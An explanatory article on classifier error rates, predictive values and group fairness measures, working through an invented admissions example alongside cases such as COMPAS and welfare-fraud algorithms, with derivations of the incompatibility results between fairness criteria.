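# True positive rates, false positive rates and posterior probabilities in classifiers that decide about people

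## From a score to a decision about each group

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts each case into one of two classes, such as "will repay the loan" and "will not repay it". Institutions that classify people usually do so in two steps. A statistical model gives each person a score that rises with the estimated chance of some outcome. The institution then picks a threshold and makes one decision for everyone at or above it and the other for everyone below. Banks grant loans this way, and some courts consult such scores when they decide on bail.

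Two numbers describe how well the decisions match the facts. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier picks out. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it picks out. Radar engineers in the Second World War began plotting one against the other, and researchers in psychology, medicine and machine learning later adopted the graph. A third number, the predictive value, is the share of people with the outcome among those the classifier picks out.

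When an institution runs one classifier on several groups of people, each group has its own true positive rate, false positive rate and posterior probabilities, and the groups can differ on one of these measures while being similar on another. The best-known dispute over such a difference concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of rearrest. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no later arrest, 44.9 per cent of black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The makers of COMPAS replied, also correctly, that in the same data a given score went with roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

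### An invented example

The organizers of a training course want to admit applicants who will finish it. There are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, G and H. A model gives every applicant a score of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. These scores are true probabilities in both groups, so 80 of every 100 people with a score of 0.8 would finish.

| Score | G: applicants | G: would finish | H: applicants | H: would finish |
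|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 700 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 320 |

Finishing the course is the positive outcome, written Y = 1 in formulas, and admission is the positive decision. "Positive" means only that this is the outcome the classifier predicts. The course admits everyone who scores 0.5 or more, so it admits the top two bands of each group and rejects the bottom one.

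| Group G | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish | 420 true positives | 80 false negatives | 500 |
| Would not finish | 180 false positives | 320 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

| Group H | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish | 180 true positives | 140 false negatives | 320 |
| Would not finish | 120 false positives | 560 true negatives | 680 |
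| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A real course would never learn how its rejected applicants would have done. Here the example simply stipulates it.

### Six rates from two tables

Every rate in this subject is one count divided by another, and most of the confusion comes from the denominators.

| Rate | Definition | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | would finish, among all applicants | 500/1,000 = 0.50 | 320/1,000 = 0.32 |
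| True positive rate (TPR) | admitted, among those who would finish | 420/500 = 0.84 | 180/320 = 0.5625 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | admitted, among those who would not finish | 180/500 = 0.36 | 120/680 = 0.176 |
| Selection rate (q) | admitted, among all applicants | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 300/1,000 = 0.30 |
| Predictive value (PPV) | would finish, among those admitted | 420/600 = 0.70 | 180/300 = 0.60 |
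| False omission rate (FOR) | would finish, among those rejected | 80/400 = 0.20 | 140/700 = 0.20 |

Medical writers call the TPR "sensitivity" and the base rate "prevalence", and computer scientists call the TPR "recall" and the PPV "precision". The false negative rate (FNR) is one minus the TPR, or the share of would-be finishers whom the course turns away. It is 0.16 in G and 0.4375 in H.

Whether the course has a higher share of false positives in G or in H depends on the denominator. Of the applicants who would not finish, it admits 36 per cent in G and 17.6 per cent in H. Of the applicants it admits, 30 per cent in G and 40 per cent in H (120 of 300) will drop out. Long traces much of the COMPAS dispute to a switch between these two denominators.

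The TPR and FPR suit an applicant who knows that she would finish and wants to know her chances of getting a place. The course's staff know whom they have admitted and want to know how many will finish, which the PPV measures. *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors* (Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts, 2020) makes the same point about tests for crop disease. A grower deciding whether to spray has a test result but does not yet know whether the crop is diseased.

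### The two meanings of "posterior probability"

Authors use "posterior probability" for two different rows of the table above. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) treats a classifier as a noisy communication channel, with true outcomes as input and predictions as output. The paper calls the base rate, at the input, the prior probability, and the selection rate, at the output, the posterior probability. Under this definition, the posterior probability for group G is 0.60.

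The more common usage comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in light of new information. The prior is again the base rate, the new information is the decision or test result, and the posterior is the probability of the outcome given that result. Hughes and colleagues therefore class predictive values as posterior probabilities. Someone who knows only that an applicant belongs to G should estimate her chance of finishing at 0.50, and should raise that to 0.70 on learning that the course has admitted her. For an applicant from H, the same news raises the estimate from 0.32 to 0.60. News of a rejection lowers the estimate to 0.20 in either group.

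The two quantities can differ widely. In *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, Maguire and Looi (2024) consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with a TPR of 99 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent. Among 100,000 people, the test gives 99 true positives and 999 false positives. A person who tests positive therefore has a 9 per cent chance of having the disease, which is the posterior in Bayes' sense. Only 1.1 per cent of all people test positive, which is the posterior in Bargh and colleagues' sense.

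Some writers also use the phrase for the score itself, meaning the probability of the outcome given all the data the model has about one person. The textbook chapter *Classification* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both do this. To avoid confusion, the rest of the discussion uses the separate names "selection rate" and "predictive value".

### What a false positive does to the person

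In the course example, a false positive is someone who gets a place and then drops out. The error favours her, though she may regret it later. The applicant with a grievance is the false negative, who would have finished the course but was rejected. In pre-trial detention, the false positive has the grievance. The positive outcome there is rearrest and the positive decision is jail, so a false positive is someone who is jailed but would not have been rearrested.

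The decision that follows from the score is what matters, and the same score can serve either kind. Long imagines a variant he calls "COMPAS + benefit", in which officials use the risk score to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. The predictions are unchanged, but a false positive now gets the person cash. Real programmes come close to this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool of the US federal courts whose high-risk label is meant to lead to help in reducing the risk. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that predicts repeat misdemeanours so that people at high risk can be offered tailored social services. Staff act on a recommendation only if the person comes back with a new case, so a false positive wastes some of their effort and does the person almost no harm. The people the model misses are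 the ones who lose out, so *Case Study* focuses on the FOR, the FNR and, because the programme cannot serve everyone in need, the TPR.

*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), following earlier work by Saleiro and colleagues, recommends comparing groups on different error rates depending on the decision. For punitive decisions, it uses the FPR and the share of false positives among the people selected. For assistive decisions, it uses the FNR and the FOR. This is a sensible default, though a decision can be a mixture of the two. For example, someone given a place on a course she cannot finish may lose a year and the fees.

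The label "positive" is also a matter of convention. *Classification* warns that lenders often code default, the bad outcome, as positive, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. If the course did the same, dropping out would be the positive outcome and rejection the positive decision. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the FPR would become the share rejected among applicants who would finish. That share is 0.16 in G and 0.4375 in H, so H would have the higher FPR instead of G. To interpret a published FPR, readers need to know which decision counts as positive and whether people want it.

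### Moving the threshold along the ROC curve

A threshold of 0.5 is one of several options, and each option gives a group a different TPR and FPR. With a threshold above 0.8, the course admits nobody, and both rates are zero. At 0.8 it admits the top band. In G, that includes 320 of the 500 who would finish and 80 of the 500 who would not, so the TPR is 0.64 and the FPR is 0.16. At 0.5 the course also admits the middle band, and at 0.2 it admits everyone, so both rates are 1.

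| Threshold | G: (FPR, TPR) | H: (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.8 | (0.16, 0.64) | (0.029, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | (0.36, 0.84) | (0.176, 0.5625) |
| 0.2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve consists of these points, plotted with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis, and the straight lines joining them. The course can reach positions between the points by lottery, for instance by admitting everyone in the top band and a random half of the middle band. Lowering the threshold moves a group up and to the right, because it admits more people who would finish and more who would not. With this score, the course cannot change the threshold to raise the TPR without also raising the FPR. Which position on the curve it should choose depends on how bad each kind of error is.

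A classifier's operating point for a group is the (FPR, TPR) pair at which it runs. With the threshold at 0.5, G's operating point is (0.36, 0.84) and H's is (0.176, 0.5625).

A score that separates the two kinds of people well has a curve near the top left corner, while a random score would give the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the positive outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. The area is 0.79 for G and 0.71 for H, so the score separates finishers from non-finishers better in G, even though a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups. The curves cross at (0.10, 0.40). For a given FPR, H has the higher TPR to the left of that point and G has the higher TPR to the right.

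Differences of this size occur in real data. Fairlearn's *Plotting ROC curves by sensitive feature*, a guide to a free software package, fits a simple model of hospital readmission among diabetes patients and draws an ROC curve for each recorded racial group. The area under the curve ranges from 0.62 for patients recorded as Caucasian to 0.73 for those recorded as Asian.

Two groups can also have the same ROC curve and still get different error rates from a single threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, construct a score for which this happens because the threshold falls at a different point on the curve for each group. Choosing a suitable threshold for each group would make their error rates equal.

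### Measures of equality between groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and most require one or two of the rates above to be equal across groups.

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It is also called demographic parity and, in *Classification*, independence. It is the only measure here that an auditor can check without knowing anyone's true outcome, which Bargh and colleagues give as a reason for its popularity in practice. They also show that it is equivalent to a test in the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which checks whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population.

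Hardt and colleagues introduced equalised odds, which requires TPR and FPR to be equal across groups, so that all groups share one operating point. Chouldechova calls the same condition error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPR. They wanted people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Under equal opportunity, the chance of getting a loan can still differ between groups for people who would default.

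Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive value (PPV), so that people who receive a positive decision are equally likely to have the outcome in every group. *FairBED* (2026) reports that its use in healthcare is growing. A stricter form, sufficiency, also requires an equal false omission rate (FOR).

Calibration within groups is a property of the score before anyone applies a threshold. In Chouldechova's definition, people with the same score must have the same frequency of the positive outcome in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to equal that frequency, so that 80 per cent of the people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome. The weaker form suits a tool like COMPAS, whose scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities. Replacing each score with its outcome frequency turns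 the weaker form into the stronger one.

| Measure | What must be equal | G | H | Met at threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | q | 0.60 | 0.30 | no |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 0.84 | 0.5625 | no |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | 0.84 and 0.36 | 0.5625 and 0.176 | no |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 0.70 | 0.60 | no |
| Sufficiency | PPV and FOR | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.20 | no |
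| Calibration within groups | frequency of the outcome at each score | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | yes |

The example satisfies both forms of calibration but none of the other criteria. Some of these failures are arithmetically unavoidable when base rates differ. Predictive parity fails even though a given score means the same thing in both groups because, as Chouldechova explains, the PPV depends on how each group's scores are distributed above the threshold. Of the 600 people admitted from G, 400 have a score of 0.8 and 200 a score of 0.5, so the PPV is the average, 0.70. Of the 300 admitted from H, 100 have a score of 0.8 and 200 a score of 0.5, so the PPV is 0.60. If the threshold were raised to 0.8, everyone admitted would have the same score and the PPV would be 0.80 in both groups. However, the FOR, which is equal at the current threshold, would then be 0.30 for G and 0.27 for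 H.

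## Calculating selection rates and predictive values from an operating point

The course example started from complete tables of counts. Usually the only available figures are a TPR and an FPR from a validation study and a base rate from another source. Those three numbers are enough to calculate the selection rate, the PPV and the FOR.

### Deriving the formulas

Take a group of N people, of whom pN have the positive outcome. The classifier picks out a share TPR of them, which makes p·TPR·N true positives. The other (1 − p)N people do not have the outcome, and the classifier picks out a share FPR of them, which makes (1 − p)·FPR·N false positives. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives the selection rate:

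q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

The selection rate is an average of the TPR and the FPR, weighted by the proportions of people with and without the outcome, so it moves towards the FPR as the outcome gets rarer. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose mortgage classifier has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 for both younger and more experienced workers. The base rate is 0.10 for younger workers and 0.33 for more experienced ones, so the bank selects 34 per cent of applicants in the first group and 43 per cent in the second.

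Dividing the true positives by the q·N people selected gives the PPV, and dividing the p·(1 − TPR)·N false negatives by the (1 − q)·N people rejected gives the FOR. The N cancels in both:

PPV = p·TPR / q

FOR = p·(1 − TPR) / (1 − q)

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, reaches the same expression for the PPV from Bayes' rule. All three formulas reproduce the rates in the course example:

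| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.50 × 0.84 + 0.50 × 0.36 = 0.60 | 0.32 × 0.5625 + 0.68 × 0.176 = 0.30 |
| PPV | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 |
| FOR | 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20 |

Chouldechova uses a rearrangement that puts the FPR on the left. False positives make up a share 1 − PPV of the people selected, so (1 − p)·FPR = q·(1 − PPV). The PPV formula also gives q = p·TPR / PPV. Substituting this for q and dividing by 1 − p gives:

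FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

The FPR is 1 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.84 = 0.36 for G and 0.32/0.68 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.5625 = 0.176 for H. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rate of reoffending was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If the two groups had the same PPV and the same TPR, black defendants would still have 1.6 times the FPR of white defendants. Results about which fairness measures can be equal at the same time start from this fact.

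### The same formulas in odds

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives Bayes' rule in a form short enough for mental arithmetic:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) · TPR/FPR

The base rate gives the odds before the decision. Learning that someone was selected multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, the positive likelihood ratio. Learning that someone was rejected multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) instead, which gives the FOR expressed as odds.

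In G, applicants start at even odds of finishing and the likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.36 = 2.33, so admitted applicants have odds of 2.33, or a probability of 0.70. In H, the starting odds are 0.47 and the likelihood ratio is 3.19, which gives odds of 1.5 and a probability of 0.60. Admission is therefore stronger evidence of finishing in H than in G, and the PPV is lower in H only because its applicants start from lower odds.

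*Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020) gives an example in which the likelihood ratios are fixed and only the base rate changes. A forecast of crop disease has a TPR of 0.833 and an FPR of 0.156, and growers might use it in places where 5, 36 or 85 per cent of crops need treatment. The odds formula gives PPVs of 0.22, 0.75 and 0.97 respectively. The FOR also rises with the base rate. Where 5 per cent of crops need treatment, a crop with a negative forecast has a 1 per cent chance of needing it, and the grower can safely skip spraying. Where 85 per cent need treatment, that chance is 53 per cent.

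### Lines on the ROC plane

Each formula corresponds to a family of straight lines on the same axes as the ROC curves.

Solving the selection-rate formula for the TPR gives a line of slope −(1 − p)/p, and every point on it selects the same share of the group. The slope is −1 for G and −2.125 for H. H's line is steeper because H has 680 non-finishers and only 320 finishers, so one percentage point of FPR is 6.8 people and one point of TPR is 3.2. If the course has 300 places for H and lets the FPR rise by one point, it must lower the TPR by 2.125 points to stay within the 300 places. Bargh and colleagues show that each such line crosses the diagonal at (q, q), where q is the selection rate. A lottery for the same number of places would put the group at that point.

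Equal PPVs lie on a ray from the origin, because the odds formula fixes the ratio of TPR to FPR:

TPR/FPR = PPV/(1 − PPV) · (1 − p)/p

For a PPV of 0.70, the TPR must be 2.33 times the FPR in G and 4.96 times the FPR in H, but the ratio at H's operating point is only 3.19. Points of equal FOR lie on a line through (1, 1) with slope FOR/(1 − FOR) · (1 − p)/p. For the FOR of 0.20 that the two groups share, the slope is 0.25 in G and 0.53 in H. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) plots both families of lines at several base rates. When the base rate changes, the PPV lines pivot on (0, 0), where the classifier selects nobody, and the FOR lines pivot on (1, 1), where it selects everyone.

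The slope of the ray differs from the slope of the ROC curve, though *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* describes a long-standing habit in the medical literature of treating them as the same thing. In H, the ray to the operating point has a slope of 3.19, while the piece of the curve ending there, which represents the applicants who scored 0.5, has a slope of 2.125. Multiplying the ray's slope by H's starting odds of 0.47 gives odds of 1.5, which means the average person admitted has a 60 per cent chance of finishing. The same calculation with the curve's slope gives odds of 1, or a 50 per cent chance, for the last people admitted.

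These lines have a practical use in hospitals. In *Partial VOROS*, Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025) study alarms that warn staff when a patient may be deteriorating. Staff who get too many false alarms start ignoring them, and the paper cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea in which the median respondent wanted a PPV of at least 28.5 per cent. Staff can also respond to only so many alarms. The PPV requirement rules out operating points below a ray from the origin, and the limit on alarms rules out those above a line of equal selection rate. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom will deteriorate, and staff can answer 2,000 alarms. To catch 80 per cent of the deteriorating patients, the system needs an FPR below 0.22 to meet the PPV requirement and below 0.13 to stay within the 2,000 alarms. If staff could answer only 800 alarms, even a perfect classifier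 would exceed the limit, because it would raise 1,000.

### Why an ROC curve leaves out the base rate

The TPR depends only on people with the outcome and the FPR only on people without it, so neither depends on how many people of each kind there are. If nine out of ten would-be finishers in G withdrew their applications at random, the course would still admit 84 per cent of the remaining would-be finishers, and G's ROC curve would not change, but the PPV would drop from 0.70 to 0.19.

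*The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of reweighting a prior shift. A prior shift multiplies the true positives and false negatives by one constant, and the false positives and true negatives by another. It is a convenient way to apply a validation result to a new population, but it assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same there. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this assumption holds only if a person's true status alone affects the test result. A fraud model that catches crude false claims better than subtle ones will have a lower TPR in an office where most of the fraud is subtle, whatever the base rate.

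Groups G and H show how the assumption can fail. Reweighting G to H's base rate of 0.32 leaves its operating point at (0.36, 0.84) and gives a PPV of 0.52, whereas H's real PPV is 0.60. The score would also be miscalibrated for the reweighted group, because only 65 per cent of people with a score of 0.8 would finish. A given score means the same thing in G and H, but the error rates differ. Anyone who borrows a TPR and an FPR from another population is assuming instead that the error rates stay the same and the meaning of the score changes.

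Given a base rate, every point on an ROC curve has a PPV and an FOR, which are the probabilities a doctor wants when choosing a treatment. Some statisticians nevertheless think the curve is the wrong thing to look at. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that its rates "are not relevant to treatment choice", because a doctor, like the grower deciding whether to spray, starts from the test result. This seems right about a curve on its own, but too strong in general. The serious mistake is to choose a threshold from the curve without considering the base rate. Ratigan and colleagues note that the TPR and FPR alone are not enough to check a minimum PPV or a limit on alarms.

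### Searching for rare outcomes

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud model at G's operating point, with a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.36, and that 1 per cent of claimants are committing fraud. Out of 100,000 claimants, 1,000 are fraudulent and the model flags 840 of them. It also flags 36 per cent of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 35,640 people. The PPV is 840/36,480, or about 2.3 per cent.

| Base rate | Selection rate | PPV | FOR |
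|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 40.8% | 20.6% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 38.4% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 36.5% | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 36.0% | 0.23% | 0.025% |

The investigators' workload hardly shrinks as fraud gets rarer. When the base rate drops from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the number of fraudulent claimants falls a hundredfold, but the model still flags more than a third of all claimants. Nearly all of those flags are false positives, so the selection rate is close to the FPR.

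Catching all of the fraud, a TPR of 1, would barely raise the PPV, which at a 1 per cent base rate would still be only 2.7 per cent. A stricter threshold that flags only G's top band, where the TPR is 0.64 and the FPR is 0.16, does slightly better, with a PPV of 3.9 per cent, the highest this score can achieve. To get back to a PPV of 0.70 while still catching 84 per cent of the fraud, the agency would need a much better score, with an FPR of about 0.36 per cent instead of 36 per cent.

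The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that consulting firms, which often sell the algorithms, put welfare fraud at nearly 5 per cent of benefits spending, while some national auditors estimate between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent. These are shares of money, and the share of claimants could be quite different. If the same percentages applied to claimants, the model above would have a PPV of about 11 per cent using the consulting firms' estimate and below 1 per cent using the auditors'. An agency that accepts the higher estimate will therefore expect more than ten times as many of its flags to be correct as one that accepts the lower.

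A search with a low PPV can still be useful. At a 1 per cent base rate, a flagged claimant is 2.3 times as likely to be committing fraud as a claimant chosen at random, so investigators find more fraud per case than they would by random checks. Whether that justifies the false positives depends on what happens to the people flagged. A report on the website 1619 Education describes a Danish data-mining unit that selected nearly 50,000 welfare cases in 2022. Most of the people it flags turn out to be innocent, but its head, Jacobsen, replies that the algorithms do not cancel anyone's benefits and that a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is a reasonable defence if the investigation is quick and payments continue in the meantime. Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) describes agencies elsewhere that relied on such systems and wrongly accused thousands of people, some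 of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

### Reconstructing rates that an audit leaves out

Published audits often give only two or three rates. Three independent rates for a group usually determine all the others, because the four cells of the confusion matrix must add up to the whole group.

1. Make sure that all the figures describe the same group, the same data and the same threshold, and check which outcome the audit counts as positive.
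2. Convert complements into the rates used here. Specificity is 1 − FPR, the false discovery rate is 1 − PPV, and negative predictive value is 1 − FOR.
3. Use the table below to find the missing base rate or selection rate, then fill in the four cells for an imaginary 1,000 people.
4. Calculate any remaining figures that the audit reports and see whether they agree.

| Known rates | Solve for |
|---|---|
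| p, TPR, FPR | q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR |
| p, TPR, PPV | q = p·TPR / PPV |
| p, PPV, FOR | q = (p − FOR) / (PPV − FOR) |
| q, TPR, FPR | p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) |
| TPR, FPR, PPV | p/(1 − p) = PPV/(1 − PPV) · FPR/TPR |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | p = (accuracy − specificity) / (TPR − specificity) |

The row for p, PPV and FOR comes from *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, where Benger and Ligett (2026) observe that the base rate is an average of the PPV and the FOR, weighted by the shares selected and rejected. For H, the selection rate is (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30. A quick check is that the base rate must lie between the FOR and the PPV.

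Suppose an audit of H reports a base rate of 0.32, a TPR of 0.56 and a PPV of 0.60. The selection rate is then 0.32 × 0.56/0.60, or 0.299. Of every 1,000 people, the course admits 299, of whom 179 would finish and 120 would not. Of the same 1,000 people, 680 would not finish, so the FPR is 120/680, or 0.176. Of the 701 people the course rejects, 141 would finish, so the FOR is 0.20. These rates match the true ones apart from rounding.

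Suppose the audit had given the same base rate and TPR, but an FPR of 0.18 and a PPV of 0.70. The formula gives a PPV of 0.59. Allowing for rounding in the published figures gives a range of only 0.58 to 0.61, so rounding can't explain the reported 0.70. Working backwards from the TPR, FPR and PPV gives a base rate of 0.43, which suggests that the auditors may have calculated the PPV on a different sample, perhaps one that deliberately included more finishers.

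Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, allows a similar check. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that it must lie between the TPR and the specificity, and uses the last formula in the table to find the base rate it implies. Rounding can make this calculation useless when the TPR and specificity are close. If an audit reports a TPR of 0.81 and both specificity and accuracy as 0.80, the rounded figures are compatible with any base rate. If an audit reports the area under the ROC curve, that figure can be checked against limits Sameni derives from a single operating point. The area must be at least TPR × specificity and at most TPR + specificity − TPR × specificity. For G the limits are 0.54 and 0.94, so the check catches only large errors.

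Counts of people must be whole numbers, which allows a stricter test. If a group contains 50 people with the outcome, its TPR cannot be 0.85, since 42 true positives make 0.84 and 43 make 0.86. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that automates this kind of check, given the scores, their rounding and the make-up of the test data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) sets out similar tests for 20 common measures. If no table of whole-number counts fits the reported figures, at least one of the figures or the description of the data must be wrong. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the figures are right, because wrong figures can also be consistent with each other.

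An auditor may properly average rates across groups or test sets, but the averages can cause false alarms because the formulas hold exactly only for a single table. For example, the mean of the PPVs for G and H is 0.65, but pooling their applicants gives 600 finishers among 900 people admitted, a PPV of 0.67.

Fraud audits are harder because agencies usually investigate only the people they flag, so they know q and the PPV but not p. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* covers the first public figures on a British model that screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model had flagged very few fraudulent claims compared with the scale of the problem. That suggests a low TPR but doesn't determine the PPV or FPR, because a model that flags very few people can be right about most of them.

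Checking a random sample of claims gives an estimate of the missing base rate, p. With q as the selection rate, the TPR is then q·PPV/p, and the FPR is q·(1 − PPV)/(1 − p). If an agency flags 2 per cent of claimants, a fifth of them correctly, and 1 per cent of the random sample is fraudulent, the model catches 40 per cent of the fraud and flags 1.6 per cent of honest claimants. If the sample figure were 0.3 per cent, the TPR would come out at 1.33, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

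Random checks of this kind helped Lighthouse Reports examine a model at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency. The checks showed that women make no more mistakes on their benefit applications than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women for investigation. Because women's base rate was no higher, the gap had to come from a higher TPR, a higher FPR or both. Lighthouse found that women had a higher FPR, meaning that among people who had made no mistakes, the model flagged women more often than men.

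## Which fairness measures can be equal at the same time

The Swedish model flagged innocent women more often than innocent men, but this gap was not mathematically necessary. When two groups have different base rates, however, some gaps are unavoidable, and the formulas for the selection rate and predictive value are enough to prove which ones. In the proofs below, p0 and p1 are the base rates of the two groups. The proofs apply to any way of deciding, including a human judge who uses no model.

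### Statistical parity and equalised odds

Suppose two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Their selection rates are:

q0 = p0·TPR + (1 − p0)·FPR

q1 = p1·TPR + (1 − p1)·FPR

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

q0 − q1 = (p0 − p1)(TPR − FPR)

Statistical parity makes the left side zero, so either the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, the classifier selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which is no better than selecting at random.

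Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with their example of a mortgage bank that uses a classifier to choose which applications to investigate fully. Of its 6,000 experienced applicants, 2,000 would repay on time, as would 200 of its 2,000 younger applicants, so the base rates are 0.33 and 0.10. The paper compares four operating points, and the PPVs in the table's last column follow from its figures. Each cell gives the experienced group first.

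| Point | FPR | TPR | Selection rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.10 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.54, 0.21 |
| C | 0.10, 0.256 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| D | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.43, 0.23 |

At point A, the groups have equal error rates and equal selection rates, but the decisions predict repayment no better than chance. The bank investigates 600 younger applicants to find 60 who would repay, the same number it would expect to find if it chose 600 of them at random.

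Point B, where the bank ran in the earlier example, keeps equalised odds and gives up statistical parity.

At point C, selection rates are equal again and the TPR stays equal, but the FPR differs between the groups. Younger applicants who would not repay are selected two and a half times as often as experienced applicants who would not repay. At point D, selection rates and the FPR are equal, but the TPR differs. Experienced applicants who would repay have a 45 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 80 per cent for younger applicants who would repay.

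An auditor who looked only at selection rates would pass A, C and D and fail B. Bargh and colleagues think this is a real danger in the Netherlands, where studies often check nothing else. They recommend estimating the base rates before drawing conclusions.

### Predictive parity and equalised odds

Multiplying out the denominators in Chouldechova's formula gives:

p/(1 − p) · TPR · (1 − PPV) = FPR · PPV

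If two groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, the right side of the equation is the same for both. Unless TPR·(1 − PPV) is zero, the left side differs because the groups have different base-rate odds. The makers of COMPAS therefore could not have equalised its error rates while keeping its PPVs equal, except in the cases below.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes those exceptions. One is a classifier with no true positives, so everyone it selects is the wrong person. The other is a classifier with no false positives, which may still miss people it should select. For example, a fraud check that flags only claimants with a proven forgery on file might catch 30 per cent of fraud in every group and never flag an honest person. Its PPV would be 1 in every group, but its FOR would be 0.41 in a group with a base rate of 0.50 and 0.25 in a group with a base rate of 0.32.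 Sufficiency requires equal FOR as well as equal PPV, which leaves only classifiers that are always right or always wrong.

Any two of the three rates can be equal for G and H while the third differs. If the two groups had equal TPRs and equal PPVs below 1, G's FPR would be 2.125 times H's, by the same calculation applied to COMPAS above.

Predictive parity can also coexist with statistical parity. Because q·PPV = p·TPR, groups with equal selection rates q and equal PPVs must have TPRs inversely proportional to their base rates p. The training course could achieve both parities by admitting the same mixture from G as from H, 100 people with a score of 0.8 and 200 with a score of 0.5. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.30 and a PPV of 0.60. However, the course would turn away 300 people from G with scores of 0.8, and G's TPR would drop to 0.36.

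Sufficiency and statistical parity are never compatible when base rates differ. The reason is the weighted average already used to reconstruct missing rates:

p = q·PPV + (1 − q)·FOR

Two groups with the same three quantities on the right have the same base rate.

### Calibration and average scores

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is about scores before anyone applies a threshold. Its three fairness conditions are the stronger form of calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people with the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people without it.

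Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group of N people, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, which is pN. Splitting that total between the two kinds of people and dividing by N gives:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) · (1 − y)

If a score is calibrated within two groups that have different base rates, the groups can have the same average score among people with the positive outcome, and the same average among people without it, only if the score is perfect, giving 1 to everyone in the first category and 0 to everyone in the second. In an example where the score predicts who will finish a course, finishers average 0.64 in group G and 0.44 in group H, and non-finishers average 0.36 and 0.26. This result holds however the score is built, even if it uses group membership or has a random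 element.

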